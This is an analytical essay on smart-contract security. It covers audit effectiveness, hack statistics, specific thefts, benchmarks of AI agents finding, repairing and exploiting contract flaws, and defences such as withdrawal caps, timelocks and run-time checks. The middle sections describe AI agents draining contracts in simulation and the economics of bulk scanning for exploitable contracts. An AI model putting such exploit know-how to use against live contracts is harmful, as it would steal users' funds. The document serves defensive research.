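That only works if ChatGPT affected hacks in no other way, which is hard to accept when the argument begins with ChatGPT helping developers find bugs. It may also have helped thieves read the same public code. Landsman and colleagues also use ChatGPT's release to measure the effect of bounty programmes, which it made more common, but the release can't have affected hacks only through auditors and also only through bounties. The estimate for auditors implies that hacks became more common among these teams after the release, while the estimate for bounties implies that they became rarer. The two analyses use different samples, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but the mismatch is a good reason not to rely on either.

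Top-tier firms also did better in a further test based on which blockchains each protocol used. According to the paper, these firms also reduced the size of losses, but the estimate from the ChatGPT analysis (−5.5, standard error 5.1) isn't statistically significant.

Protocols had fewer hacks in the months after they started a bounty programme, but timing could explain much of this. Landsman and colleagues also found that a hack made a protocol 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to start a programme within six months. If a protocol is hacked, starts a programme and then goes a year without another hack, the programme will seem to have helped even if it did nothing. Protocols also become safer with age by this measure, since nearly 80% of the hacks came in the first six months after launch.

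When an auditor's client is hacked, the auditor's market share falls by about four percentage points within three months, roughly a fifth of a top-tier firm's average share. After six months there is no clear loss, so the fear of losing business probably gives auditors only a modest incentive to be thorough.

### Where most of the money goes

Contract bugs are the most common cause of thefts but not the most expensive. This holds in three counts, two of them from companies that sell audits.

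| Source and period | Contract bugs | Costliest other category |
|---|---|---|
| CoinGecko, January 2025 to July 2026 | 135 attacks, $777 million | Infrastructure and suppliers: 9 attacks, $1.81 billion |
| Hacken, April to June 2026 | 44 attacks, $88 million | Operational failures: 21 attacks, $675 million |
| CertiK's *Hack3d H1 2026 Report* (2026), January to June 2026 | 204 attacks, $152 million | Compromised wallets: 33 attacks, $445 million |

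Hacken attributes 44 of the quarter's 67 incidents to contract bugs, but only about 11% of the $764 million in losses. For all of 2025, it attributes about 13% of losses to errors in contract code ($512 million of roughly $4 billion).

Percentages like these depend on a handful of thefts. Two attacks, on Kelp DAO and Drift, made up three-quarters of the losses in Hacken's quarter. Without them, contract bugs would have caused 47% of the losses. Crowdfund Insider's *Bitcoin and Crypto Security Losses Hit $3.63 Billion as Attacks Outrun Audits* reports that the ten largest attacks in CoinGecko's data took more than 72.5% of the money. In Beyer's data, eight of the 218 attacks took half. A protocol's developers are therefore more likely to face a contract bug than a stolen key, even though stolen keys cost the industry more.

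The trackers also disagree about what counts as an incident. Immunefi, which runs bounty programmes, counted 207 hacks and $972 million in losses in the first half of 2026, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). Hacken's figures for the two quarters add up to 111 incidents and $1.25 billion. They include $282 million stolen from one person who gave their wallet's recovery details to someone posing as technical support, and that one theft is about as large as the difference between the two dollar totals.

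### Kelp DAO and Drift

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether earning rewards. People can move rsETH between blockchains over a bridge, which releases tokens on one blockchain after a verifier confirms that someone has sent them from another. Kelp had set up its bridge to require only one verifier, run by the bridge company LayerZero.

In April 2026 attackers, whom Hacken links to North Korea, fed this verifier false data, and it approved a transfer that had never happened. Kelp's system then released about 116,500 unbacked rsETH. The attackers used these as collateral to borrow ether on the lending protocol Aave, leaving about $177 million in bad debt. Hacken puts the total theft at $292 million. The attack worked without a bug in the contracts because they were set up to trust that one verifier.

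Drift, a protocol on the Solana blockchain, had lost $285 million earlier that month. The attackers spent about six months deceiving the people who held its keys and obtained signed approvals for transactions that would run later. On Solana, whoever holds such an approval can use it without asking the signers again. The attackers created a worthless token, inflated its price and used the approvals to empty Drift's vaults in about twelve minutes. Drift had no timelock, so nobody had time to read the transactions and stop them.

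Hacken says that a conventional code audit wouldn't have caught either problem. That is probably right about the audits people usually buy, but a reviewer who can't foresee the theft of a key can still ask how much damage a stolen key could do. A reviewer can also notice design choices such as a single verifier or a missing timelock in advance. Resolv Labs had a similar design weakness. It had been audited 18 times when a thief stole a key from its cloud provider and created 80 million unbacked tokens. Hacken notes that an hourly limit on how many tokens the contract could create would have greatly reduced the $25 million loss, and auditors can recommend such a limit without knowing anything about the company's cloud account.

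(Hacken's own token has had a similar problem. Dev.ua reports that an attacker was able to create 900 million of them.)

### How often thieves exploit code that auditors had checked

CoinGecko found that only about 11% of attacks on audited projects (roughly 16 of 147) exploited a flaw in something the auditors had checked. The other attackers used third-party infrastructure, deception, code added after the audit, or standard functions they had learned to abuse. Hacken says all 14 audited projects attacked in the second quarter lost money through something outside the audit's scope.

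Some of those losses still came from contract code. Developers often leave an old version of a contract running when they release a new one, and later audits cover only the new one. Thetanuts lost $2.1 million from an old vault whose logic nobody had reviewed since its original audit. Raydium lost $1.3 million through old contracts. Its website no longer let users deposit into them, but they still accepted deposits from anyone who called them directly.

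The 11% figure also depends on how narrowly one defines what auditors had checked. If a function was in scope and thieves found a way to abuse it, most clients would say the auditors had missed something. Hacken lists donation attacks among the flaws that often fall outside traditional code reviews. One of these attacks hit the lending protocol Venus in early 2026, after reviews by five firms. But the weakness had been documented since 2022 and had caused a loss at Venus's branch on another blockchain 13 months earlier, so any of the five firms could reasonably have looked for it. Audit firms have an interest in defining the scope narrowly after a theft, though CoinGecko doesn't sell audits and its figure is low too.

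### The thefts that never happened

Beyer compared 23,818 published audit findings with the causes of losses from theft. Logic errors, poor code quality and missing input checks made up 37.6% of the findings but caused only 3.8% of the losses. Stolen keys and deception caused about 44% of the losses and hardly appear in audit reports.

Beyer warns that audit findings and exploits describe different populations, so the mismatch between them doesn't show that auditors spend their time on unimportant problems. As OpenZeppelin pointed out after the Balancer theft, prevented thefts don't make the news. If audits worked perfectly on contract code, every remaining loss would come from somewhere else, and the mismatch would be even larger.

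The findings include 4,098 that auditors graded critical or high. Nobody knows how many of these would have led to thefts. Beyer cites Perez and Livshits, who found that attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of 23,327 contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable. If 2% of the auditors' serious findings would have been exploited, the audits prevented about 80 thefts, compared with the 218 that happened. This is a rough guess. A human auditor's "critical" should mean more than a tool's warning, but some of the findings were in code that never held much money.

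The missing thefts also make the results of the best-known test of automated tools harder to interpret. In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023) ran five tools on the contracts involved in 127 attacks, which caused $2.3 billion in losses. The tools could have prevented 11 of the attacks, all involving reentrancy, which accounted for $149 million of the losses. Only 32 of the attacks exploited a type of flaw the tools were designed to find.

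The most common cause, found in 42 attacks, was a missing step or check, as in the Euler attack. Tools can rarely detect such an omission without a specification. Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that tools that use a specification supplied by the user might have prevented 47 attacks. They didn't run those tools, so the estimate rests on their judgement of which flaws the tools could detect.

All 127 attacks succeeded, so the sample leaves out every contract whose developers ran a tool, saw a warning and fixed the bug. The tools may therefore prevent much more than 8% of the attacks that would otherwise happen. The tools also predate AI models that could read contracts well.

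BetterBank's auditors, like Uranium's, found a serious flaw but rated it low severity. They supplied a patch, which the developers didn't fully apply before launch, and in 2025 a thief took about $5 million. A study that records only whether a protocol had an audit would count this as a failed audit, although the audit report contained most of the information needed to prevent the theft.

A randomised trial could measure the effect of audits directly by offering free audits to half of the protocols that applied. If 4% of protocols were hacked in their first six months and an audit halved that rate, the trial would need about 1,100 protocols in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is over half as many as Landsman and colleagues could find from five years of launches. A cheaper study would follow individual serious findings and record whether the developers fixed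 each one before launch and how much money the contract went on to hold.

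## AI models as readers of public contract code

Most of the thefts described so far needed a skilled person to spend days or weeks reading someone else's code. Few contracts held enough money to justify that much work, so publishing code was safer than it sounds. AI models that can read contracts have greatly reduced this work for everyone. Developers can use a model to look for flaws before launch, and thieves can use one to search thousands of contracts that nobody maintains.

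### Anthropic's test on contracts that thieves had robbed

In December 2025 Anthropic published *Smart Contracts*, a study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues. They built SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts on three blockchains that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. The set leaves out thefts that relied on stolen keys or deception.

For each contract, an AI agent (a model that can run commands on its own) received the source code, the contract's balances and a private copy of the blockchain, so nothing ran on a live one. It had an hour to find a flaw and write a program that made money from it. The agent started with a million units of the blockchain's currency and succeeded if it finished with at least 0.1 units more.

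Ten models, given up to eight tries at each contract, together exploited 207 of the 405. Their training data may have included detailed published accounts of many of these thefts. Xiao and colleagues therefore separately counted thefts after the models' knowledge cutoffs, which they put at June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 2025 for the others. Three models together exploited 19 of these 34 contracts, for up to $4.6 million in simulated money. Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts robbed after its cutoff, while the best agents a year earlier had exploited 2%.

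The study's conclusion that AI agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits is too broad, because the figure pools several models with eight tries each, covers only flaws in code, and comes from contracts the researchers already knew were exploitable. Two contracts also made up 92% of the money, so the total is a poor measure of a typical case.

The team also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known vulnerabilities. Both agents found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. A single run of GPT-5 over all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract.

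These scores went out of date quickly. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in May with 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026, later than any tested model's cutoff. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, again with eight tries each, and took $35 million in simulation. The sample is small, and Anthropic was testing its own models, but a perfect score is unlikely to be luck.

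### Finding, repairing and exploiting

SCONE-bench scores models only on theft. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test, built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm, that also covers finding and repairing flaws. The test uses 117 serious vulnerabilities (120 at launch) from 40 audits, most of which were open bug-finding competitions.

In the detection test, an agent audits a project and scores points for each flaw it finds that human auditors had also reported. In the repair test, it must edit the code so that the attack fails and the contract still works. In the exploit test, it tries to drain a contract on a private blockchain, and a program checks whether the money moved.

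The best scores at launch were 72% for exploiting vulnerabilities, 45.6% for detecting them and 41.5% for repairing them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI now puts the exploiting score at 71%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was released about six months earlier.

Agents had a higher success rate at exploiting flaws than at finding them. One reason, which TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* mentions, is that the exploit and repair tests used smaller sets of flaws. An agent can also tell that an exploit has worked when the money moves, but it can't tell whether an audit has found every flaw. OpenAI reports that agents sometimes stop auditing after finding one.

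The test material has problems too. About 36 of the 40 projects date from before August 2025, so some models had probably seen the audit reports during training. OpenZeppelin (2026) looked at the newer material, which models were less likely to have memorised, and found at least four flaws labelled "high severity" that can't be exploited. One was a supposed reentrancy attack on a trading pool, but each nested call still subtracts from the caller's balance, and the whole transaction fails if the caller tries to withdraw more than they own. An agent that correctly reported no flaw there would have lost points.

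### Why the results disagree

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, reran the detection and exploit tests with more combinations of models and tools, and added 22 real thefts that happened after every model in the study was released. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws behind these thefts. Five agents each tried to exploit all 22 cases, and none of the 110 attempts succeeded.

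The agents had a harder job than those in Anthropic's tests, which may explain why the results differ. They had to look up the blockchain's records themselves and obtain whatever tokens an attack needed, whereas SCONE-bench supplied the balances and a million units of currency. The experiments also ended in early March 2026, and newer models may be able to do what those agents couldn't. Mythos Preview had its perfect score on SCONE-bench by late May.

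Peng and colleagues also found that rankings were unstable. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools came second at detection on EVMbench and last on the real thefts. A developer who picks an auditing model from a leaderboard may therefore get one that does poorly on their own code.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger test that covers all three skills, using 541 real thefts from 2020 to 2026. The best agent overall was GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex. It cost $1.30 per contract for detection and about $2.40 for each of the other tasks.

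| Test | Finding | Exploiting | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench at launch, best score for each task | 45.6% | 72% | 41.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, 22 real thefts | 65% | 0% | Not tested |
| Cheng and colleagues, 12 real thefts | Not scored | 100% | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

The percentages in the last row measure different things. In the exploit test, the agent was told which function was faulty and what kind of flaw it had, so it did not have to find the flaw itself. The 43.7% is the average share of the real thief's profit that the agent took, not the share of contracts it exploited.

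The agent did worst at repairs, even though it also saw the original attack for that task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show why repair is difficult to score. Its changes stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but ordinary users could still do what they had done before in only 1.1% of cases. A contract can block every attack by refusing all transactions, but then nobody can use it. Even a repair that passes may have a new flaw that the old transactions don't reveal, as Euler's did in 2022.

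The detection scores don't account for false alarms. EVMbench counts how many known flaws an agent reports, and OpenAI has no reliable way to tell whether an extra report is a mistake or a flaw the human auditors missed. Every contract in Huang and colleagues' test has a real flaw, so the test can't measure how often an agent would flag a sound contract.

Serious flaws are rare, so even a model with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. If 10 contracts in 10,000 have a serious flaw, and a model flags 6 of those along with 1% of the sound contracts, the developers get 6 real alarms and about 100 false ones. A thief can easily sort them by trying each attack on a private copy of the blockchain and keeping the ones that make money. Developers can do this too, but they also need to know about flaws that the model noticed but couldn't exploit, and someone has to check those by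 hand.

Chaliasos (2026), in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, reports that bug bounty programmes are filling up with AI-written reports, many of them duplicates or nonsense. Some projects have closed their programmes as a result, which also shuts out people who have found real bugs. Chaliasos works for the audit firm zkSecurity and led the 2023 test of automated tools.

### Why small and forgotten contracts become targets

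A thief who scans contracts in bulk makes money if

$$qV > c,$$

where $q$ is the chance that a scan produces a working exploit, $V$ is the average amount stolen and $c$ is the cost of a scan. In Anthropic's scan of 2,849 contracts, $q$ was 2 in 2,849 and $V$ was $1,847, so the left side was about $1.30. The cost was $1.22. The scan therefore barely paid for itself, with a profit of about $109 per exploit.

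If the cost of a scan halves, a thief can break even on contracts that hold half as much. Costs have been falling by more than that. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the amount of text a model had to process per successful exploit fell by 65.8% between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, released less than six months apart. Better models also raise $q$. A contract can therefore become worth attacking even if its code and balance have not changed.

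Thefts became more frequent in 2026. Chaliasos cites the security firm PeckShield, which counted 16 in January, 15 in February and 20 in March, then around 40 in each of the next three months and a record 50 in August. He describes exploits of smaller projects as growing exponentially, though these monthly totals look more like a sudden jump in April. Losses in August were about half of July's despite the record count, so the average theft seems to have been smaller.

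Some of the exploited contracts were old. Thieves stole about $2.2 million from Aztec Connect, a retired privacy service, on each of two occasions within a few days in June. The second theft used a different flaw, so it wasn't just a copy of the first. Thetanuts, Raydium and Balancer's first version also lost money through old contracts.

But Chaliasos doesn't cite evidence that AI helped with any particular one of these thefts. His closest example involves two other projects whose developers hadn't finished setting up their proof systems correctly. He says a very simple prompt finds the mistake immediately. This shows that a model could have found it, but not that the people who exploited it used one. One of those groups exploited it to rescue about $1.5 million for the money's owners.

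The rise has other possible explanations. The number of abandoned contracts grows every year, thieves can reuse published exploits, as they did after the Balancer theft, and trackers may have become better at noticing small incidents. Cheap AI search fits the pattern of more frequent, smaller thefts, and the tests show that models were capable of it by then. It probably contributed, but the evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show how much. Records from AI companies or thieves' computers would be better evidence, as would a comparison of how often thieves robbed old, unchanged contracts before and after capable models came out.

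### How a review ages when the code stays the same

Chaliasos argues that in most cases an audit from three years ago is "almost worthless", even if nobody has changed the code since. He is partly right, even though the audit's findings are as true as they ever were. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 contracts have a serious flaw. Audits would find 140 of the flaws, and the developers would fix them, leaving 60. The table shows how many contracts thieves would rob, depending on how good they are at finding flaws.

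| Share of remaining flaws that thieves find | Thefts without audits | Thefts with audits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 3 |
| 80% | 160 | 48 |

The audits prevent 70% of thefts in both rows, but the share of audited contracts that are robbed is 16 times as high in the second row, at 48 in 1,000 compared with 3 in 1,000 in the first. Someone who decided years ago that the lower risk was acceptable might not accept the higher one.

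For the same reason, a contract's history without thefts becomes a less reliable sign that it is safe. Five years without a theft are good evidence that thieves couldn't find a profitable flaw in that time, but weaker evidence that a better model won't find one next year.

Chaliasos therefore recommends continuous review, in which developers rerun AI tools on their code whenever the tools improve. He also recommends updating the tools after each bug so they can find similar ones elsewhere in the code. zkSecurity sells such a service, but the argument doesn't depend on that. In 2021, Trail of Bits left open a question about Balancer's rounding, and repeating a cheap search every few months would have given Balancer many more chances to answer it.

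### The BN254 warning

A review can also suddenly become invalid when an assumption the code depends on stops being true. The consultancy ABDK reviewed the cryptography, proof system and contracts of Tornado Cash, the mixing service whose voters approved a malicious proposal in 2023. According to Tornado Cash's own documentation, the reviewers found no critical issues and the developers fixed all the others.

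To withdraw money, a Tornado Cash user submits a zero-knowledge proof that they own one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The contract checks the proof with arithmetic on an elliptic curve called BN254. The check is reliable only if certain calculations on that curve would take too long for anyone to finish. If this mathematical assumption is false, the contract can check every proof exactly as its code specifies and still pay a thief.

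Cryptographers measure the strength of such assumptions in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Zellic's *BN254 security level*, a note in an audit of a different project, put the curve at about 102 bits instead of the 128 people had once expected. Breaking it would therefore take about 67 million ($2^{26}$) times less work than expected, but still far more than anyone could do. Zellic saw no direct danger at the time, but warned that further research might weaken the curve again.

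On 6 December 2026 Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso of the Ethereum Foundation announced that the curve BN254 "should now be treated as insecure", even against attackers without a quantum computer. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) says some other services that use the curve can change their code through a governance vote. Tornado Cash can't do this, so the researchers told its users to withdraw their money calmly over the coming weeks.

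Molly White, who runs the site Web3 Is Going Just Great, notes that the announcement didn't explain the weakness or give the cost of an attack. Drake wrote separately that there was a "material chance" of someone emptying Tornado Cash with one forged proof. Nobody had reported an attack by then, and neither White nor CoinLab attributes the discovery to AI.

Estimates of the money in Tornado Cash at the time range from $444 million to $491 million. Users withdrew about $7.4 million in the first three hours. At that pace, emptying the pools would take about a week. Nobody could change the main pools' contracts, which had protected them from the attacker who took over Tornado Cash's voting in 2023 but now also prevented a switch to a safer curve.

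Another audit of the contracts a month earlier, by people or by a model, would have found the same correct code. A reviewer can list the assumptions, as Zellic did. Someone then has to keep checking those assumptions for as long as the contracts hold money.

### Whether public code now favours thieves

Xiao and colleagues expect the time between publishing a faulty contract and losing the money in it to keep shrinking. They also point out that the agents that attack contracts can be used to repair them, and they published their benchmark so developers could test their own code. OpenAI has promised $10 million in credits for defensive security work.

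Developers have some advantages over thieves. They can search for flaws before the contract holds any money, when a fix is easy and they aren't racing a thief. They also know what they meant the code to do, which a thief has to infer. The search costs a few dollars per contract, so even a small project can afford it. zkSecurity says its AI tools found real vulnerabilities in several cryptographic libraries, including one from the internet company Cloudflare, but missed some that the firm found later. Peng and colleagues suggest using agents as a first filter, so that human auditors can spend their time on flaws specific to a protocol.

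These advantages help only if developers use them, and a search before launch is limited to the models available at the time, while a thief can wait for a better one. Developers who can upgrade their contract can run the new model too and fix what it finds, but many cannot. Only 153 of the 541 exploited contracts that Huang and colleagues collected were behind proxies. For most of the others, developers who found a flaw after launch could at best have warned people to withdraw their money.

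Hiding the source code wouldn't solve this. In the same collection, thieves robbed 116 contracts for which only the bytecode was public. Models can work from bytecode too, and they are likely to get better at it, so secrecy will probably protect less over time. Secrecy would also make the code harder to read for outsiders who want to help.

Public code therefore gives an advantage to whoever searches it first, but only if they can act on what they find. Anthropic's scan of new contracts found two flaws before any thief had used them, but the developers of the first contract didn't reply to the researchers, and there was no way to contact the developer of the second. While the researchers were arranging a rescue for the first contract, an anonymous volunteer recovered the money and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the flaw in the second contract, a thief found it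 too and took about $1,000.

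## Limits, delays and checks during execution

Besides having their code reviewed, developers can add controls that limit the damage from flaws the reviewers miss. Trail of Bits recommended such secondary controls after the Balancer theft, because even very carefully built software carries some risk that its developers have to accept. Five such controls are common.

| Defence | What it does | When it acts |
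|---|---|---|
| Run-time check | Tests an invariant during each transaction and undoes the transaction if the test fails | During an attack |
| Cap | Refuses withdrawals above a set total per period | During an attack |
| Timelock | Makes an approved action wait before it runs | Before the action |
| Pause | Lets a named person or group halt some or all functions | Once they know of an attack |
| Monitoring | Watches transactions, then alerts people or triggers a pause | At the first sign of an attack |

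Transactions are all-or-nothing, so if a run-time check fails at the last step, every earlier step is undone too. Euler's `checkLiquidity` worked this way in the functions that called it. A run-time check only has to handle the input that arrived, while a proof has to cover every possible input. Certora had to simplify the mathematics for its proofs about Balancer's pools, for example, but the pools could still have compared the share price before and after each swap and undone any swap that lowered it.

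### A withdrawal cap in numbers

Suppose a savings contract holds $100 million, and a thief finds a way to withdraw other people's money. Without a cap, one transaction can take everything. With a cap, withdrawals draw on an allowance of $2 million, which refills steadily at $2 million a day:

```
withdraw(amount):
    allowance = min(2 million, allowance + refill since last call)
    require amount <= allowance
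    allowance = allowance - amount
    pay the caller
```

The thief can take $2 million at once, and then whatever refills until someone pauses the contract.

| Time until the pause | Most the thief can take |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | $2.08 million |
| 1 day | $4 million |
| 1 week | $16 million |
| 49 days | $100 million |

Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, a study of bridges between blockchains, give the general rule. If $V$ is the money at risk, $C_0$ the starting allowance, $r$ the refill rate and $\Delta$ the time until defenders stop the contract, then

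$$\text{loss} \leq \min\{V,\; C_0 + r\Delta\}.$$

If nobody is watching, $\Delta$ keeps growing and the cap only makes the theft slower.

The cap can also delay honest customers. On an ordinary day they might withdraw $500,000 between them and never notice it. But a customer with $10 million needs at least four days to withdraw it all, and if bad news makes people want $40 million back, the last of them waits 19 days. Someone could also use up the allowance on purpose by taking a flash loan of $2 million, depositing it, withdrawing it and repaying the loan. The developers could prevent this by letting each deposit raise the allowance by the same amount, but then a thief could also take any money that people deposited during an attack.

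A cap can be looser in normal times if it tightens when something looks wrong. *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026) describes a bridge that lowers its withdrawal limits when messages between blockchains arrive late, and raises them again without a vote. In a replay of 547 days, this made the worst shortfall caused by the bridge 73% smaller. The idea comes from the trading halts that US regulators introduced in stock markets after the 1987 crash.

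Ahmadvand and colleagues modelled how a cap and an emergency stop would have changed losses in 72 bridge hacks. They assumed a $1 million allowance that refills daily and a stop after one hour. In the model, the $292 million theft from Kelp DAO shrinks to about $1.04 million. Some other thefts remain larger than that, but total losses fall from $3.52 billion to $123 million. This reduction follows mostly from the assumptions, and the model doesn't count the harm to customers of a bridge that lets out only $1 million a day. With preventive controls added, the headline result is a 105-fold cut in losses. That drops to 18-fold with a $5 million allowance and a stop after a day.

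The cap also has to cover every way funds can be taken. In nine of the 36 modelled thefts through code bugs, the thief used contracts that had standing permission to spend from customers' own wallets. A cap on the bridge's ordinary transfers would not have applied to these thefts.

### Run-time checks tested on past thefts

In *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 23 kinds of run-time check drawn from research papers, existing protocols and audits. Their tool, Trace2Inv, set each contract's limits from its past transactions, for example by finding the largest withdrawal so far. They tried it on 42 contracts exploited in 27 thefts of more than $300,000 each between February 2020 and August 2022. Trace2Inv used 70% of each contract's earlier transactions to set the limits, and the team used the rest to count false alarms.

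| Check | Thefts blocked (of 27) | Honest transactions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on tokens leaving in one call | 17 | 0.4% |
| Only users' own accounts may call, not other contracts | 15 | 0.2% |
| No deposit and withdrawal from one account in the same block | 11 | 0% |
| Prices must stay within their past range | 5 | 22.3% |
| Combination that blocked the most thefts | 23 | 3.99% |
| Best combination with under 1% false alarms | 20 | 0.28% |

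The price check did badly because prices move. Once a price leaves its old range, the check can block everybody until someone updates it.

On the four contracts where the team measured running costs, the combinations added at most 0.68%, assuming the contracts used a cheaper kind of temporary storage that Ethereum had just introduced. Without that storage, the increase was at most 4.09%.

Thieves can read the checks too, so Chen and colleagues considered how they might adapt. The cap in the table limits each call, not the total, but 12 of the 17 thefts it blocked would have failed even if the thief had adapted. Many thefts depend on moving a huge sum at once, often to distort a price. In the other five, the thief could have changed the attack and taken about as much. The team also looked at ten honest transactions that exceeded the cap, and all ten users could have split their payments into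 smaller ones.

The rule against calls from other contracts always limited composability. The team also warned that a planned change to Ethereum would let attackers get around the rule, and Ethereum has since allowed users' own accounts to run code. Both combinations in the table include this rule, so they would probably block fewer thefts today.

People can write more precise checks by hand. In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, 2026), two researchers studied past thefts for up to eight hours each, looking for a check that would have stopped each one. They found checks for 28 thefts, and all 28 worked when the team replayed the attacks. They found none for 25 others, even though they already knew how each theft had happened. Three automated tools together found only two of the 28 checks.

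The team also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions, and 98.3% gave the same result with the new check in place. Two busy tokens supplied 93% of the transactions, so that average mostly reflects how the check affected them. At Yearn, a service that invests deposits, the check blocked 88 of 93 earlier calls, all from a routine maintenance bot that the researchers had accidentally locked out. Across all the contracts, about 970 of the 1,526 transactions that changed were honest. Most of the rest were earlier thefts or uses that the developers had never intended.

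*Enforcing Control Flow Integrity on DeFi Smart Contracts* (Chen, Minwalla and colleagues, 2025) presents CrossGuard, a tool meant to work without a separate rule for each contract. It allows simple patterns of calls and undoes any transaction with a more complicated pattern, such as a reentrant call, unless an administrator has approved that pattern. CrossGuard blocked 35 of 37 past attacks and 0.26% of legitimate transactions, and added 3.53% to running costs. But it can't stop a theft that takes a single ordinary call, as many bridge thefts do.

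A blockchain's operators can also enforce checks from outside the contract. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes a system that the Linea blockchain adopted in January 2026. Developers register rules, and the operator that orders transactions simulates each one and drops any that would break a rule. One possible rule is that a healthy account can't become open to liquidation within a single transaction, as happened at Euler in 2023. Euler was among the first protocols to use the system. Elem and Talmon say that it produces no false alarms by design, but that is true only if the rule is right, and the check at Yearn also worked exactly as written.

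### How much time defenders have

Most thieves put an attack contract on the blockchain before they use it, and anyone can then inspect its bytecode. *SoK* (2022), a survey of DeFi attacks, found a gap between this step and the first harm in 103 of the attacks (56%). The gap averaged about an hour for attacks on flaws in the protocols themselves, and the longest lasted about 25 days.

An hour is enough time for a program to intervene. *BACKRUNNER* (2024) describes a tool that copies or rewrites a thief's contract so that defenders can use it first and move the money to safety. It produced a working rescue for 38 of 54 past attacks, and could have saved more than $160 million at Euler. It failed when the thief ran the whole attack while the contract was still being set up, because there was nothing to copy beforehand. *LookAhead* (2024) reports that only a small portion of attacks worked this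 way. The largest theft from Balancer did too. *SoK* suggested that thieves left a gap between deploying a contract and using it because no tool could yet exploit the delay. If so, the gap may disappear as such tools become common.

*DeFiFusion* (2026) presents a tool that detects price manipulation within seconds, and argues that this leaves time to pause a contract while the network confirms the transaction. This seems wrong for a theft that takes only one transaction, because the tool needs event logs that exist only after the transaction has run, and pausing the contract then doesn't undo it. A fast alarm can still protect funds that the thief hasn't yet taken and would need another transaction to steal.

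People are much slower. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents and found reliable timing for 52 interventions. Small groups of key holders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an attack, appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. Cork Protocol's team paused its remaining markets within about an hour, but the thief had already emptied the first market attacked.

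Councils had a higher average success score than key holders, 54% against 38%, but this is weak evidence that councils do better, because there were only nine council cases and the two groups faced different attacks. Votes averaged 88% across five cases, but most of these were about recovering money after someone else had frozen it or after the theft was over.

A timelock gives defenders time to respond if the attacker must first change the contract. Ahmadvand and colleagues report the timing of seven bridge thefts that began with a change of owner, signers or code. In four of them, the money left within an hour of the change, and at DIMO it took 24 seconds. A 48-hour delay would have let defenders see the change and cancel it. A timelock also delays honest repairs, as Compound found in 2021. Developers can reduce this problem by making a contract quick to stop but slow to change, though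 customers can't use it while they wait for the repair.

### Emergency powers and trust

Anyone who can pause or upgrade a contract may misuse that power or lose the key to a thief. In ten of the bridge hacks, attackers stole an administrator's key or an insider misused one, and the losses totaled $176 million. Ahmadvand and colleagues recommend separate keys for stopping a bridge and for moving its money. A thief who had only the key for stopping the bridge could block customers' access to their money but couldn't take it.

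Elem and Talmon put the trade-off into a formula. For a given emergency power, let $T$ be the cost of the trust it loses by existing, $t$ the time it takes to contain an attack, and $b$ the disruption from using it. If an attack of type $h$ has probability $p_h$ and does damage at rate $d_h$, the expected cost is

$$T + \sum_h p_h\,(t\,d_h + b).$$

Giving one person a pause key makes $t$ small but $T$ large, and requiring a vote does the opposite. The formula shows what a choice depends on, but Elem and Talmon admit that nobody can estimate $T$ or $b$ with much confidence. They looked for evidence about $T$ in 271 online posts about interventions, whose average sentiment was +0.028 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is almost exactly neutral, though they take it as a sign that communities tend to accept interventions. The average also leaves out people who stayed away because someone held an emergency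 key.

Narrowing the power can lower $T$. The exchange Curve has an emergency committee that can stop certain rewards but can't freeze deposits or withdrawals. StakeWise's team started a vote to give up the powers that had been used to recover its tokens after the Balancer theft. However, a narrow power can fail to stop a theft. Sonic froze the attacker's account within two hours, but 78.5% of the money still got out through transfers authorised by signature.

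Other developers set a date on which the power to pause a contract expires. At Balancer, that date had passed before anyone exploited the flaw. Elem and Talmon suggest that this power should expire only after the code has met conditions such as formal verification or a long bounty programme with no critical findings. But Certora had verified properties of Balancer's stable pools by 2022, so requiring formal verification might not have kept the pause available either.

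### Why a narrow guarantee is easier to prove

Compare two claims about a contract: "no withdrawal before seven days" and "this contract is honest". The first is about two times. For every withdrawal, it says that

$$t_{\text{paid}} - t_{\text{requested}} \geq 7 \text{ days}.$$

To prove this guarantee, a reviewer finds every instruction that can pay money out and confirms that each one checks the date of the request and that nobody can backdate a request. They don't need to know whether the customer's balance is right, how the contract calculates prices or which other contracts it may interact with, because the guarantee would hold even with errors in all three.

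To prove the second claim, someone would first have to define an honest contract by stating what every customer should receive in every situation. The DAO's developers never wrote this down, and the properties Certora proved for Balancer covered only part of it.

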